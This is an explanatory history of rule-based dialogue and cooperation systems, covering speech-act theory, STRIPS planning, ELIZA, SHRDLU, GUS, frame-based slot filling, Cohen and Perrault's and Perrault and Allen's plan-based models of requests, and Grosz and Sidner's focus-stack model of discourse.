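# Rule-based dialogue and cooperation systems of the 1980s and 1990s: what they achieved and why statistical methods replaced them

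## What were these systems, and what ideas did they start from?

Rule-based dialogue and cooperation systems are computer programs that converse with people, or work alongside people and other programs, by following rules that their builders wrote by hand. Artificial intelligence researchers built most of the well-known ones between about 1979 and 2000. One acted as an information clerk at a railway station, another helped its user plan the evacuation of an island, and others had animated faces and gestures. The builders decided what each program should conclude from a sentence and what it should do next. Statistical methods, which make these choices using probabilities or values estimated from examples, began to take over the same jobs in the 1990s.

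An example from Perrault and Allen's *A Plan-Based Analysis of Indirect Speech Acts* (1980) shows the difficulty these programs faced. A customer asks a shop clerk, "Where are the steaks?", and the clerk answers, "How many do you want?" Taken literally, the clerk has not answered, since he names no place. His reply makes sense only if he has inferred that the customer wants steaks and has then decided to get them himself. That decision is his own, since he might have made it even if the customer had meant to get the steaks without help.

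To give the clerk's answer, a program therefore has to infer a goal that the speaker hasn't stated. It needs some knowledge of why people ask where things are, a rule that makes it adopt another person's goal, and a way to detect that it still lacks a number. Philosophers of language had already described much of this, though not with computers in mind, and the rest came from work on automatic planning.

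### Speaking as a kind of acting

In work published in 1962, the British philosopher J. L. Austin drew attention to sentences that are neither true nor false. For example, a person who says "I do" at the altar is taking part in a wedding, not describing one. Austin first tried to separate such "performatives" from ordinary statements, but he could not draw a rigorous line between them and concluded that every utterance is an action of some sort.

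He then distinguished three things a speaker does at once. A good example, from Cohen and Perrault's *Elements of a Plan-Based Theory of Speech Acts* (1979), is "We have to get up early tomorrow", said at a party. The locutionary act is uttering those words with their ordinary meaning. The illocutionary act is what the speaker does in uttering them, which here could be making a plain assertion, giving the host an excuse or asking a companion to leave. The perlocution is the effect on the hearer, such as the companion being persuaded and fetching the coats, and it is outside the speaker's control. The term "speech act" normally refers to the illocutionary act. An indirect speech act is one where the form of the sentence suggests one act but the speaker intends another, as with "Can you pass the salt?"

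Austin's student John Searle went further in 1969 and tried to list what must hold for a speech act to succeed. Take a customer who asks the clerk to wrap the steaks. In Cohen and Perrault's summary, Searle's conditions for a request come out as follows:

- The clerk can hear, and the customer is not joking or acting.
- The sentence concerns a future act by the clerk.
- The clerk is able to wrap the steaks, the customer believes he is, and it is not obvious to both of them that he would wrap them anyway.
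- The customer wants him to do it (the sincerity condition).
- The utterance is an attempt to get him to do it (the essential condition).
- The customer intends the clerk to recognise that she is making this attempt.

The last condition comes from Paul Grice, who analysed meaning in terms of intention in 1957. Roughly, a speaker means something by an utterance if she intends it to affect her audience, and intends this to happen because the audience recognises that intention. Grice's test case is a man who throws a coin out of the window so that a greedy visitor will run after it. The visitor may leave, but the man has not told him to, because the trick can work without the visitor realising that his host wants him gone. Similarly, slamming a door communicates anger only if the person outside takes the slam as deliberate and meant for him.

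Searle's list already looks a little like a program specification. Grice's analysis is harder to implement, because the program has to represent both what the speaker wants and what she wants it to conclude about her wants. Cohen and Perrault objected that Searle gave no way to check whether his definitions were adequate. They proposed testing a definition by putting it into a planning program and seeing whether the program makes requests in the situations where a person would.

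### Planning with preconditions and effects

They had in mind the planning method STRIPS, which Richard Fikes and Nils Nilsson developed at the Stanford Research Institute. *STRIPS* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1971) describes a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a given state of the world to one in which a given goal is true. A plan operator formally describes each action by its preconditions (what must be true before the action) and its effects (what the action changes).

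The standard illustration uses toy blocks, and James Allen, in *Conversational Systems* (2021), gives it with only two, B1 and B2. The operator is STACK(x, y), which puts block x on block y. Its preconditions are Clear(x) and Clear(y), meaning that nothing sits on either block, and its effect is On(x, y). Suppose both blocks stand on a table with nothing on top of them, and the goal is On(B1, B2). A typical planner works backwards:

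1. It looks for an operator with an effect that matches the goal, and finds STACK with x = B1 and y = B2.
2. It checks the preconditions, Clear(B1) and Clear(B2), against the starting state.
3. Both hold, so the plan is complete and has one step.

If a third block had been sitting on B2, Clear(B2) would have been false and would have become a new goal. The planner would then have looked for an action that clears B2, checked that action's preconditions, and continued this way until every remaining precondition was true in the starting state.

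Kane (2021), in *Management of Open-Domain Dialogue for Virtual Conversational Agents*, states the arithmetic behind this compactly. A state *s* is a set of facts, and an operator has a set of facts it adds and a set it deletes. If the preconditions hold in *s*, the new state is

(*s* − deleted facts) ∪ added facts,

and if they do not hold, nothing changes. With the blocks, a full version of STACK would delete Clear(B2) as well as adding On(B1, B2), because B2 now has a block on it.

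The formula rests on the large assumption that anything not mentioned in an operator stays the same. In earlier planners based on pure logic, someone had to state this for each action, writing down, to use Cohen and Perrault's example, that telephoning a friend does not change the height of the Eiffel Tower. STRIPS applied the assumption automatically, but because it stood outside the program's logic, it was difficult to prove a plan correct. Cohen and Perrault accepted this drawback, as most builders of planners had by then.

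Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Frame-Based Dialogue Systems*, credit Bertram Bruce with first suggesting, in 1975, that if speech acts are actions, a program should plan them like any others. Asking someone a question then becomes a step in a plan, like stacking a block, except that it changes what another person believes. To understand an utterance, a program can run the planner in reverse and infer the plan that the utterance belongs to.

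### Three earlier programs

People had been conversing with computers for more than a decade before these systems appeared. The first well-known program, Joseph Weizenbaum's ELIZA (1966), imitated a psychotherapist by matching sentences against patterns. *Chatbots & Dialogue Systems* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2021) reproduces a rule that turns "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you". Each rule was tied to a ranked keyword. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" (rank 5) outranked "I" (rank 0), so the program printed "Who in particular are you thinking of?" If no keyword matched, it could give a stock reply such as "Please go on". The program had no representation of what a sentence meant. Even so, one member of Weizenbaum's staff asked him to leave the room while she talked to it. Allen's explanation is that users interpreted the replies in ways that made them sensible,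 and that a therapist can get by without revealing any knowledge of the world.

SHRDLU, which Terry Winograd described in 1972, took orders and questions in English and controlled an imaginary arm that moved blocks and pyramids around on a screen. According to Wasserman's *Physical Object Representation and Generalization* (1985), a parser worked out the possible readings of a sentence, a second component chose one by checking where the blocks were, and a third reasoned out an answer or a series of moves. When a user asked whether the table could pick up blocks, SHRDLU answered no, because it had a rule that only its own arm could move things. Wasserman thought the program's small world hid most of its limitations. According to Allen, later researchers found that the techniques did not carry over to other subjects. Allen still rates SHRDLU above ELIZA as science, because SHRDLU embodied a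 theory of language that could turn out to be wrong, whereas anyone who found a sentence ELIZA could not handle could just add another rule.

GUS, short for Genial Understander System, came from Daniel Bobrow and five colleagues at the Xerox Palo Alto Research Center in 1977. It played a travel agent for clients who wanted a simple return trip to one city in California. On the first page of their paper, which Maas (2022) reproduces in *Dialog system design*, Bobrow and his colleagues admitted that there are "much more convenient ways to plan a trip" and asked for a "sympathetic and highly cooperative" user. Within those limits, GUS could respond fairly naturally at times. When it asked one client what time he wanted to leave, he replied that he had to be in San Diego before 10 am, and GUS offered him a flight that landed at 9:15.

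### How a frame runs a conversation

GUS could do this because it organised the conversation around a frame, i.e., a form with named slots, such as city and date, that the program fills by asking questions. Allen reduces the method, as builders used it in the 1990s, to a loop:

1. Match the user's words against the patterns for each slot, and fill whatever slots match.
2. If every slot that is not optional has a value, send the query to the database.
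3. Otherwise put the question that belongs to the first empty slot, and go back to step 1.

He traces it through a flight enquiry. The user asks, "When does USAIR 101 leave?", which fills three slots. The city is still missing, so the program asks "What airport?", and the user answers "Chicago".

| Slot | What the program looks for | If the slot is empty | After the first sentence | After "Chicago" |
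|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flight | an airline and a number | ask "what flight" | US101 | US101 |
| Event | leave, depart or arrive | ask "are you arriving or leaving" | leave | leave |
| City | a city name | ask "what airport" | empty | Chicago |
| Query type | "when" or "what time" | obligatory | when | when |
| Time range | a time | optional | empty | empty |

Only the optional slot is empty now, so the program looks up the departure time of flight 101 from Chicago and reports 3 PM.

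Frames let users give information before the program asked for it, which a simpler design with a fixed order of questions would have ignored or misread. A user who asked for a one-way flight from San Francisco to Denver on Tuesday after five had filled most of the form in one sentence, and the program skipped the questions it no longer needed. GUS's builders could also attach small rules to slots, for example to make a flight's destination the default city for a hotel booking.

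The patterns could be as simple as a list of phrases ("wake me up", "set an alarm", "get me up"), but Phoenix, a research system of the 1990s, had a hand-written grammar with thousands of rules for picking slot values out of sentences.

### Four lines of work and two kinds of rules

Most of the later research falls into four lines, which overlapped in time and often shared authors. In *Advancing Social Intelligence in AI Agents* (2024), Mathur, Liang and Morency collected 3,257 papers on socially capable AI from 1979 to 2023 and found that the early ones mostly relied on rules. The table combines some of their examples with dates from Jurafsky and Martin's historical notes and Allen's lecture.

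| Line of work | What the rules had to settle | Starting points | Later rule-based work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreting speech acts | what a speaker is trying to do with a sentence | Bruce 1975; Cohen and Perrault 1979; Perrault and Allen 1980 | Pautler and Quilici 1998, on the effects of speech acts |
| Following dialogue | how a sentence fits the conversation and the task so far | Grosz 1977; Litman and Allen 1987 | McRoy and Hirst 1993; the TRAINS and TRIPS planning systems, 1995 and 1998 |
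| Cooperation among agents | what members of a group must believe and intend in order to act together | Levesque, Cohen and Nunes 1990; Grosz and Sidner 1990 | d'Inverno and colleagues 1997 |
| Animated characters | when a face or body should move, and how, during speech | Pelachaud and colleagues 1991 | Cassell and colleagues 1994; Pelachaud and colleagues 1996 |

Statistical methods and rule-based systems overlapped during this period. Researchers were already training models to fill slots in 1991, when work on animated characters had barely begun.

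The term "rule-based" covers both the elaborate reasoning about beliefs and goals that Perrault and Allen wanted and the form-filling of GUS, and the difference matters for the rest of this history. Suppose a shop's program has a frame with two slots, item and quantity. "Where are the steaks?" fills the item slot, and because the quantity slot is still empty, the program responds, "How many do you want?" This is the clerk's answer, but the program has inferred nothing about the customer. The programmer had assumed that everyone who talks to the program has come to buy something, so a cleaner who needed to find the meat counter would get the same response. A program that reasons about plans could in principle tell the cleaner from the customer, but only if someone had written down both goals and the knowledge needed to distinguish them.

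According to Allen, a frame-based program copes fairly well with speech recognition errors because it looks only for the information that fills its frame, and the same loop works for any task that can be laid out as a form. But Allen also notes that each conversation can cover only one operation, which the builders must have anticipated. A form with fixed slots could not support the kind of planning done with TRIPS, a system that helped plan an island evacuation, because its user could add goals, change actions and compare alternatives as the plan developed.

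Different kinds of rule-based dialogue system fared differently, so general verdicts on them need some care. Commercial phone assistants of the 2010s ran largely on frames, but Allen estimated that by 2021 very few researchers still worked on conversational systems driven by a theory of dialogue.

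## How did a program work out what a speaker wanted?

A clerk who answers a customer with "How many do you want?" has inferred a goal that the customer never stated. To do the same, a program needed a notation for what one person believes about another person's beliefs and goals, and definitions of requesting and informing in that notation. Cohen and Perrault provided both in 1979, for a program that planned its own speech acts. Perrault and James Allen then revised the definitions and used them to infer the plan behind a speaker's sentence.

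### Beliefs about beliefs

Cohen and Perrault wrote "A believes that P" as A BELIEVE (P) and "A wants P" as A WANT (P). P can itself be a statement about what somebody believes or wants, so the two operators nest. For instance, S usually tells H that P because S wants H to believe it, which is written S WANT (H BELIEVE (P)).

A program that can disagree with its user needs two levels of nesting: what it believes, and what it believes the user believes. A successful liar needs three, because he has to believe that his victim believes that he believes what he said. A victim who detects the lie needs four, and there seems to be no upper limit. Philosophers had argued that face-to-face conversation involves mutual belief, in which all parties believe something, believe the others believe it, and so on without end. Cohen represented this endless series with a data structure that loops back on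 itself. According to Perrault, Allen and Cohen, in *Speech Acts as a Basis for Understanding Dialogue Coherence* (1978), three levels were typically enough to hold it.

The notation also has to separate three statements that are easy to confuse:

- The clerk believes that the train leaves from gate 8.
- The clerk believes that the train has a gate.
- The clerk knows which gate the train leaves from.

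A passenger who wants to ask the clerk must believe the last of these, but she doesn't need to know the number herself. With ∃x for "there is an x", the last two come out as

CLERK BELIEVE (∃x: x is the train's gate)

∃x: CLERK BELIEVE (x is the train's gate)

and the only difference is whether ∃x stands inside the belief or outside it.

Cohen and Perrault assumed the following axioms, where *a* is any agent, ⇒ means "implies" and ¬ means "not":

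1. *a* BELIEVE (all axioms of predicate logic)
2. *a* BELIEVE (P) ⇒ *a* BELIEVE (*a* BELIEVE (P))
3. *a* BELIEVE (P) or *a* BELIEVE (Q) ⇒ *a* BELIEVE (P or Q)
4. *a* BELIEVE (P and Q) ⇔ *a* BELIEVE (P) and *a* BELIEVE (Q)
5. *a* BELIEVE (P) ⇒ ¬ *a* BELIEVE (¬P)
6. *a* BELIEVE (P ⇒ Q) ⇒ (*a* BELIEVE (P) ⇒ *a* BELIEVE (Q))
7. ∃x *a* BELIEVE (P(x)) ⇒ *a* BELIEVE (∃x P(x))
8. All agents believe that all agents believe 1 to 7.

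Under Axiom 7, anyone who knows which gate it is also believes that there is a gate, but no axiom allows the reverse inference. A person who satisfied all the axioms would draw every possible conclusion from his beliefs, and Cohen and Perrault admitted that this was too strong an assumption about human beings.

### Requesting and informing as plan operators

Their operators have two kinds of precondition. A "cando" precondition states what must hold for the action to be possible, and a "want" precondition states that the agent wants to do it. In the first versions, with S for the speaker and H for the hearer, they defined two speech acts and two steps that follow from them:

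| Operator | Cando preconditions | Want precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| REQUEST(S, H, ACT) | S BELIEVE H CANDO ACT; S BELIEVE H BELIEVE H CANDO ACT | S BELIEVE S WANT to make this request | H BELIEVE S BELIEVE S WANT ACT |
| CAUSE-TO-WANT(S, H, ACT) | H BELIEVE S BELIEVE S WANT ACT | none | H BELIEVE H WANT ACT |
| INFORM(S, H, P) | S BELIEVE P | S BELIEVE S WANT to inform H of this | H BELIEVE S BELIEVE P |
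| CONVINCE(S, H, P) | H BELIEVE S BELIEVE P | none | H BELIEVE P |

REQUEST only gets the hearer to believe that the speaker wants something done. If the hearer refuses, the speaker has still made a request. Getting the hearer to want to do it is a perlocution, an effect the request itself doesn't guarantee, so Cohen and Perrault put it into a separate step, CAUSE-TO-WANT. CONVINCE is the corresponding step for INFORM.

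Both of these extra steps are crude, as Cohen and Perrault said themselves. H wants whatever he thinks S wants of him, and believes whatever he thinks S believes. Oddly, this means a liar can come to believe his own lie. Once his victim believes it, CONVINCE lets the liar adopt the belief because the victim holds it.

Suppose the program is in a room with John and wants him outside. It plans as follows:

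1. John would be outside if he moved there. The cando precondition of moving, that he is in the room now, already holds.
2. The want precondition, that John wants to move, does not hold, so it becomes a new goal.
3. CAUSE-TO-WANT would achieve this goal if John believed that the program wanted him to move.
4. REQUEST has that effect and its preconditions hold, so the program asks John to leave.

If the program had believed that John already wanted to go, it would have stopped at step 2 and said nothing. This accounts for one of Searle's conditions on requests, that it must not be obvious the hearer would do the act anyway. Searle had suspected that the condition applied to purposeful behaviour generally, and in this program it follows from the planner taking no action towards a goal it believes is already true.

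Cohen's program, OSCAR, could also chain speech acts. In an example from Perrault and colleagues, OSCAR is outside a closed door and wants the user, who is inside, to open it. If OSCAR believes that opening the door takes a key and that the user doesn't know where the key is, it can plan to say, "Please open the door. The key is in the closet."

### Why two good definitions did not make a question

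When a program S asks Joe where Mary is, it is requesting that he inform it of her location, so the operators should combine as REQUEST(S, JOE, INFORM(JOE, S, P)). But P has to be a complete proposition, such as "Mary is in the kitchen". The program can't construct the plan without filling in P, and if it could do that, it would have no need to ask.

Cohen and Perrault repaired this with two more versions of INFORM, using a formulation that they credit to Allen:

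| Operator | Cando precondition | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| INFORMREF(S, H, D) | ∃y S BELIEVE (the D is y) | ∃y H BELIEVE S BELIEVE (the D is y) |
| INFORMIF(S, H, P) | S BELIEVE (P) or S BELIEVE (¬P) | H BELIEVE S BELIEVE (P) or H BELIEVE S BELIEVE (¬P) |

INFORMREF and INFORMIF both have the usual want precondition. D is a description, such as "location of Mary". Because ∃y is outside the belief, the program can plan for Joe to perform INFORMREF without itself knowing where Mary is, provided it believes that there is some place where Joe thinks she is. Requesting this INFORMREF amounts to asking "Where is Mary?" A request for an INFORMIF is a yes/no question, such as "Is Mary in the room?"

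A harder test was a request to make a request, such as telling John, "Ask Tom to tell me where the key is." REQUEST had the cando precondition that the speaker believes the hearer can do the act. John would be the speaker when he asked Tom, so the program would have to establish that John believed Tom knew where the key was before making its own request. People who send messages through others don't usually check this first. Cohen and Perrault therefore reduced the precondition to H CANDO ACT, which requires only that the hearer can do the act, whatever the speaker believes. They also argued that the request itself gives John the information he needs, because he can infer from it that the program believes Tom knows.

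Combining definitions in this way exposed faults that nobody would have noticed by looking at REQUEST or INFORM alone, which is probably the best argument for writing speech acts as operators. Cohen and Perrault judged the program's success by intuition, asking whether it spoke as a person would, though they thought this could perhaps become an empirical test.

### Planning run backwards

OSCAR started from a goal and planned what to say to achieve it. A listener has to infer the speaker's goal from the words, which is difficult when the speech act is indirect. "Can you pass the salt?", for example, is worded as a question about ability but is usually a request.

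Perrault and Allen split each utterance into a surface act and an intended one. The surface act depends only on the form of the sentence. A statement is an S.INFORM, and an order or a question is an S.REQUEST. They redefined the intended acts, REQUEST and the various kinds of INFORM, by giving each a body, which is the means by which the speaker performs it. The body of REQUEST is that the hearer believes the speaker wants him to do the act, and its effect is now that the hearer wants to do it. In the simplest case, "Pass the salt", the effect of the surface act matches the body of REQUEST, so the hearer needs to infer nothing more.

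For other cases he needs rules that lead from what the speaker seems to want to what else she may want. Most of them are planning rules turned round. A planner that wants some effect looks for an action that produces it, so an observer who sees someone wanting the action can guess that she wants the effect. Suppose Anna is speaking and Sam is listening:

| Rule | If Sam believes that Anna wants… | …he may infer that she wants |
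|---|---|---|
| Action–effect | an action to happen | its effect |
| Precondition–action | the precondition of an action to hold | the action |
| Body–action | the body of an action to come about | the action |
| Know-positive | to know whether P is true | P to be true |
| Know-negative | to know whether P is true | P to be false |
| Want | somebody to want to do an action | that person to do it |

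None of these inferences is logically valid. They only propose candidates, and two of them contradict each other.

Perrault and Allen then assumed that everybody reasons with these rules and knows that others do too. Sam can therefore apply each rule one level deeper. If Anna wants him to recognise that she wants an action, he may infer that she wants him to recognise that she wants its effect. These deeper rules distinguish a hint from a lucky guess by the listener, which is much the same purpose as Grice's example of the coin thrown out of the window.

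### "Can you tell me the secret?"

Anna asks Sam, "Can you tell me the secret?" On the surface she has asked him to say whether he can. Perrault and Allen describe two ways in which he might end up telling her. They write out the formal steps for "Do you know the secret?", which works almost identically because one has to know a secret in order to tell it. Slightly condensed, the steps are:

| | Sam guesses her goal | Sam recognises what she meant him to recognise |
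|---|---|---|
| 1 | Anna is requesting a yes or a no (body–action) | She wants him to recognise that she wants to know whether he can tell her (deeper action–effect) |
| 2 | She wants to know whether he can tell her (action–effect) | She wants him to recognise that she wants him to be able to (deeper know-positive) |
| 3 | She wants him to be able to (know-positive) | She wants him to recognise that she wants him to tell her (deeper precondition–action) |
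| 4 | She wants him to tell her (precondition–action) | She is requesting that he tell her (body–action) |
| 5 | She wants to know the secret (action–effect) | She wants to know the secret (action–effect) |

In the left-hand column, Anna asks a yes/no question, and Sam tells her the secret because he is helpful. In the right-hand column, she asks for the secret itself, because step 3 is the body of a REQUEST.

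*Plans, Inference, and Indirect Speech Acts* (Allen and Perrault, 1979) gives the example of a passenger who asks a clerk, "Do you know when the Windsor train leaves?" The clerk could take this as a literal question about what he knows or as a request for the departure time. If he replies, "Yes, at 3:15," an observer can't tell which interpretation he used. The difference shows when he is unable to give the time. If he took the question literally, he can simply answer it, but if he took it as a request, he owes the passenger an explanation.

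The program could not recognise another reading of "Do you know the secret?" If Anna and Sam both know that she knows the secret, she may be asking in order to offer to tell him if he doesn't. Recognising this offer requires a representation of conditional actions, which Perrault and Allen did not have.

### How the program chose between readings

At any moment several rules may apply, so the program rated its partial plans and always worked on the best one next. A plan lost points if:

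- it contained an action whose preconditions were false, or which its agent was unable to do;
- it contained an action whose effects were already true, or which the planner didn't want.

When several incompatible inferences started from the same point, they had to share its rating.

If Anna asks Sam, "Do you have the salt?" at a table where everyone can see that Sam has it, the literal reading is that she wants to find out something she already knows. The program therefore rates that reading lower and interprets the question as a request for the salt. A parent leaving a child at a station may ask, "Do you know when the train leaves?" and want only a yes. Here the program would presumably choose the literal reading, because the parent already knows the time and would gain nothing from hearing it.

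Another heuristic preferred inferences at the deepest level, on the assumption that listeners read intention into an utterance whenever they can. It gave way if several incompatible inferences were possible there, because a speaker could not then count on the listener picking the right one. Perrault and Allen show the effect with two questions about a late train:

- "Do you know that the Rapido is late?"
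- "Do you believe that the Rapido is late?"

People can use the "know" question to break the news, but not the "believe" question. In the theory, to know something is to believe it and for it to be true. Under the know-negative rule, Anna would therefore want Sam not to believe that the train is late, while letting him see that she believes it is. This would defeat itself, so only the know-positive rule is left. She wants him to know that the train is late, and her question counts as an INFORM. With "believe", she might want him to believe it or not to believe it. Neither wish defeats itself, so the two inferences cancel out and the question is taken literally. A small difference between the definitions of "know" and "believe" thus predicts a difference that English speakers can hear, which is some of the best evidence in the paper.

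### The clerk who said more than he was asked

Allen built the recognition method into a program that acted as an information clerk at a railway station in Toronto. Passengers there mostly want to board a train or meet one, and their exchanges with the clerk are short. The program could therefore use the inference rules to work forwards from the sentence and the planning rules to work backwards from the goal of boarding or meeting a train. It then tried to join the two partial plans.

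Once it has a plan for the passenger, the clerk looks for obstacles, which Allen and Perrault define as goals that the speaker can't easily achieve without help. One of the examples that Perrault and colleagues give is the fragment "The 3:15 train to Windsor?":

1. The clerk takes it as a request about a train to Windsor, with 3:15 as either the arrival or the departure time.
2. Only departing trains have destinations other than Toronto, so the passenger wants to board this one.
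3. She knows when the train leaves, but probably not where from.
4. The missing place is an obstacle, and the clerk removes it by saying, "Gate 8."

The passenger hadn't mentioned a gate or spoken a full sentence. For the same reason, the answer to "When does the next train to Montreal leave?" can be "At 6:15 at Gate 7". Someone who asks for the nearest service station can be told "It's closed", because "Two blocks east" would be correct but misleading.

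If the passenger asks, "When is the Windsor train?", the clerk cannot tell whether she means the train to Windsor or the one from it. He makes it his goal to find out, and the planner produces the question "The train to Windsor?" without needing a separate rule for clarifying questions. When she says yes, he resumes the original inference and answers, "3:15."

In 1978 Allen was still implementing the algorithms for these exchanges. By 1980, according to Perrault and Allen, the program parsed simple English sentences, printed the speech acts it had recognised and their contents, and handled every example in their paper. They had chosen those examples themselves, so the result shows that the rules work together in a running program but gives little evidence of how it would have handled real passengers. They also expected a practical system to skip many of the inference steps to save time.

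### Was all this reasoning necessary?

The linguists David Gordon and George Lakoff had proposed something much simpler in 1971. They started from what must hold if A is to ask B sincerely to do something:

1. A wants it done.
2. B can do it.
3. B is willing to do it.
4. B would not do it without being asked.

Under their rules, A can make the request indirectly by stating the first condition ("I want you to pass the salt") or by asking about any of the others ("Can you pass the salt?" for the second). Each rule links one literal form directly to an indirect one, so no planning is involved.

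Perrault and Allen objected that the rules miss some requests and don't explain why other sentences fail to be requests:

| Sentence | Can it be a request for the salt? | Explanation from planning |
|---|---|---|
| "Is the salt near you?" | yes | Sam must be near the salt to reach it, and must have it to pass it |
| "John asked me to ask you to pass the salt." | yes | Sam can infer the effects of the act she reports, among them that she wants to ask him |
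| "Do I want the salt?" | no | Anna can't learn about her own mind by asking Sam |
| "Does he want to pass the salt?" | no | The answer brings her no closer to getting Sam to pass it |

In the planning account, all four sentences follow from preconditions and effects that the program needs anyway. A programmer could instead add a rule for each of the first two, but the list of rules would keep growing and would still not explain the last two.

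However, Perrault and Allen conceded that their account finds requests where speakers normally don't make them. "Can you reach the salt?" is normally a request and "Are you able to reach the salt?" normally isn't, but both ask about the same precondition, and the inference rules treat them alike. The linguist Jerrold Sadock had suggested that the first is an idiom for a request. But people sometimes answer "Yes" and then pass the salt, so it still works as a literal question too. The word "please" raises a similar problem. A speaker who wants the window closed can say "Can you close the window, please?" but not "It's cold in here, please".

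Perrault and Allen could not see how to fix this without making their ratings depend on a sentence's wording, which they had tried to keep out of the reasoning. Their theory therefore seems better at identifying which sentences could serve as requests than which ones people actually use that way. Identifying the ones people use seems to require some knowledge of convention.

### What they left out

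All of this work covered requests, statements and questions, in conversations where both parties cooperate on a single task and never change the subject. Cohen and Perrault chose these acts because beliefs and goals seemed enough to define them, and they explicitly excluded obligations and feelings. They therefore could not handle promises, which create obligations, or warnings, which need some notion of danger. The operators could not describe actions with several steps in sequence or in parallel, and Perrault and Allen did not examine "why" and "how" questions.

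Perrault and colleagues end with a puzzle. A shady businessman's secretary tells him that the tax authorities are on the phone, and he replies, "I'm not here." She understands him perfectly even though his reply is plainly false, but the researchers did not know how tolerant a program would have to be to do the same.

Allen and Perrault's model couldn't represent obligation, which mattered even for questions. They wrote that a clerk who recognises an indirect request and can't fulfil it is "obliged" to give a reason, but the clerk in their model answers because he has adopted the passenger's goal as his own. A surly clerk who doesn't care whether she catches her train would still normally be expected to reply. Fifteen years later, David Traum and Allen's *Discourse Obligations in Dialogue Processing* (1994) proposed adding obligation to belief, goal and intention, and used it to explain why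 an answer follows a question.

### Feelings and manners

David Pautler and Alex Quilici pointed out in *A Computational Model of Social Perlocutions* (1998) that research on text generation had concentrated on informing and requesting, with the purpose of convincing or persuading. But people also apologise, congratulate and thank each other, mostly to influence what the other person will feel or think of them. Pautler and Quilici's program, LetterGen, wrote letters and e-mails intended to have these effects.

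They sorted the effects of a speech act on its hearer into seven kinds. These begin with his beliefs about what the speaker said and meant, and go on to:

- whether she intends to help or harm him,
- who is responsible for what,
- what sort of person she is,
- his emotions,
- his goals,
- his relationship with her.

One effect of an utterance can cause another. For example, an apology can lead the hearer to believe that the speaker feels regret, and so to infer that she is accountable, conscientious and likable. He then likes her more, and their relationship grows stronger.

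Plan operators represent such chains of effects poorly. An operator has a flat list of effects, so the builder must either flatten the whole chain into one list or make every link a separate action. Cohen and Perrault had done the latter with CONVINCE and CAUSE-TO-WANT, which is manageable for one link but clumsy for six. Pautler and Quilici instead built a large graph with speech acts at the bottom and effects above them, attached conditions to the links, and had the program follow the links up and down.

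In their main example the user wants to turn down an invitation to give a talk:

1. LetterGen finds the effect the user wants, that the host believes he won't attend, and follows the links down to the act of declining.
2. It follows the links back up from declining to look for side effects, and finds that the host may think him impolite.
3. This conflicts with a goal that LetterGen assumes every user has, so it looks for an effect that would offset the damage.
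4. From there it follows the links down again, and arrives at thanking and apologising.

The finished letter thanks the host, declines, expresses regret, cites a previous commitment and recommends a colleague. It assures the host that the colleague knows the work and asks the host to contact him directly. A writer who only wanted to pass on the information could have done so in one sentence.

Pautler and Quilici found that 40 kinds of speech act fitted their scheme. This is evidence that the scheme is broad, but it doesn't show that people who receive the letters react as the graph predicts. The program used more than 400 effects and constraints to cover about a dozen types of letter. It ignored whether the writer was the reader's employer or employee, and it assumed that the writer always wanted to be polite. Asking the user for more background would have helped, but too many questions would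 have cancelled out the work the program saved.

LetterGen also wrote letters but did not read them. Pautler and Quilici considered running the model in reverse, as Allen had done with plans, so that a program could read a letter and infer its writer's social motives. They expected this to be difficult. The writer of the refusal might have thanked his host to reduce what he owed, to avoid seeming curt, to make a good impression, or out of habit.

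## How did a program follow a long conversation and repair a misunderstanding?

Allen's railway clerk dealt with one or two sentences at a time. In a longer conversation, people put a subject aside and come back to it, and a phrase like "the screw" can refer to different things within a few minutes. In the 1970s Barbara Grosz began studying this in dialogues where an expert talks an apprentice through a mechanical job. *Attention, Intentions, and the Structure of Discourse* (Grosz and Sidner, 1986) analyses one of these dialogues, in which the apprentice must take a flywheel off a shaft.

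The expert tells the apprentice to loosen the two setscrews that hold the wheel on and then pull the wheel off. The apprentice can find only one screw until he realises he is looking at the wrong wheel. He complains that his tool is awkward, but finds an angle at which it works. The wheel still won't move with both screws loose, so the expert recommends a wheelpuller. The apprentice knows what one looks like but not how to use it. The expert has him hold it up and then begins, "Loosen the screw in the center".

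So far, the only screws either of them has mentioned are the two setscrews, which are already loose. A program that searched back through the conversation for the last screw mentioned would pick one of those. But the expert means the large screw in the middle of the wheelpuller.

### A stack of things in focus

Grosz and Sidner's model divides the structure of a conversation into three parts. The first is the grouping of utterances into segments, much as words group into phrases. The second is the purpose of each segment, which the person who starts it intends the other to recognise, as in Grice's analysis of meaning. The third is the attentional state, which is what is prominent in the conversation at a given moment.

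The model represents the attentional state as a stack, a pile in which a program adds and removes items only at the top. The items are "focus spaces", one for each segment still in progress, and each contains the segment's purpose and the objects that matter in it. If a new segment's purpose serves the purpose of the segment just before it, its focus space goes on top (a "push"). If it serves only some earlier purpose, the program first removes every space above that earlier one (a "pop"). For the flywheel this gives:

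| Segment | What sets it off | Purpose | Stack, top first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The expert gives the job | The apprentice should remove the flywheel | 1 (flywheel, setscrews) |
| 2 | A setscrew is missing | The expert should tell him where it is | 2 (the two screws), 1 |
| 3 | The tool is awkward | The expert should identify another tool | 3 (Allen wrench, keys), 1 |
| 4 | The wheel is stuck | The expert should tell him how to get it off | 4 (flywheel, setscrews), 1 |
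| 5 | The expert suggests a wheelpuller | The apprentice should know how to use it | 5 (wheelpuller), 4, 1 |

Finding another tool helps to remove the flywheel but not to locate the missing screw, so space 2 comes off the stack before space 3 goes on. Space 3 comes off in the same way when the apprentice reports that the wheel is stuck. Using the wheelpuller helps with the stuck wheel, so space 4 stays in place and space 5 goes on top of it. The program interprets "the screw in the center" by searching the stack from the top. A wheelpuller has two small screws that fasten its side arms and a large one in the centre, so the program finds the right screw before it reaches the setscrews. This works only if someone has entered the parts of a wheelpuller into the program.

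The stack also accounts for interruptions. In another of Grosz and Sidner's examples, a speaker says that John came by and left the groceries, breaks off to shout "Stop that you kids", and continues, "and I put them away after he left". Listeners take "them" to mean the groceries, even though the children were mentioned more recently. In the model, the shout has an unrelated purpose, so its focus space goes onto the stack with a barrier beneath it, which prevents pronouns in the interruption from referring to the groceries. When the interruption ends, the model removes its focus space, including the children, and the space containing the groceries is on top again.

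Speakers often signal these moves with short phrases. "Anyway" marks a return to something earlier, and "speaking of John" introduces a digression that keeps John in focus. But "now" can open a new subject or return to an old one. Sometimes speakers give no signal, and the listener has to work out the move from the meaning of the sentence.

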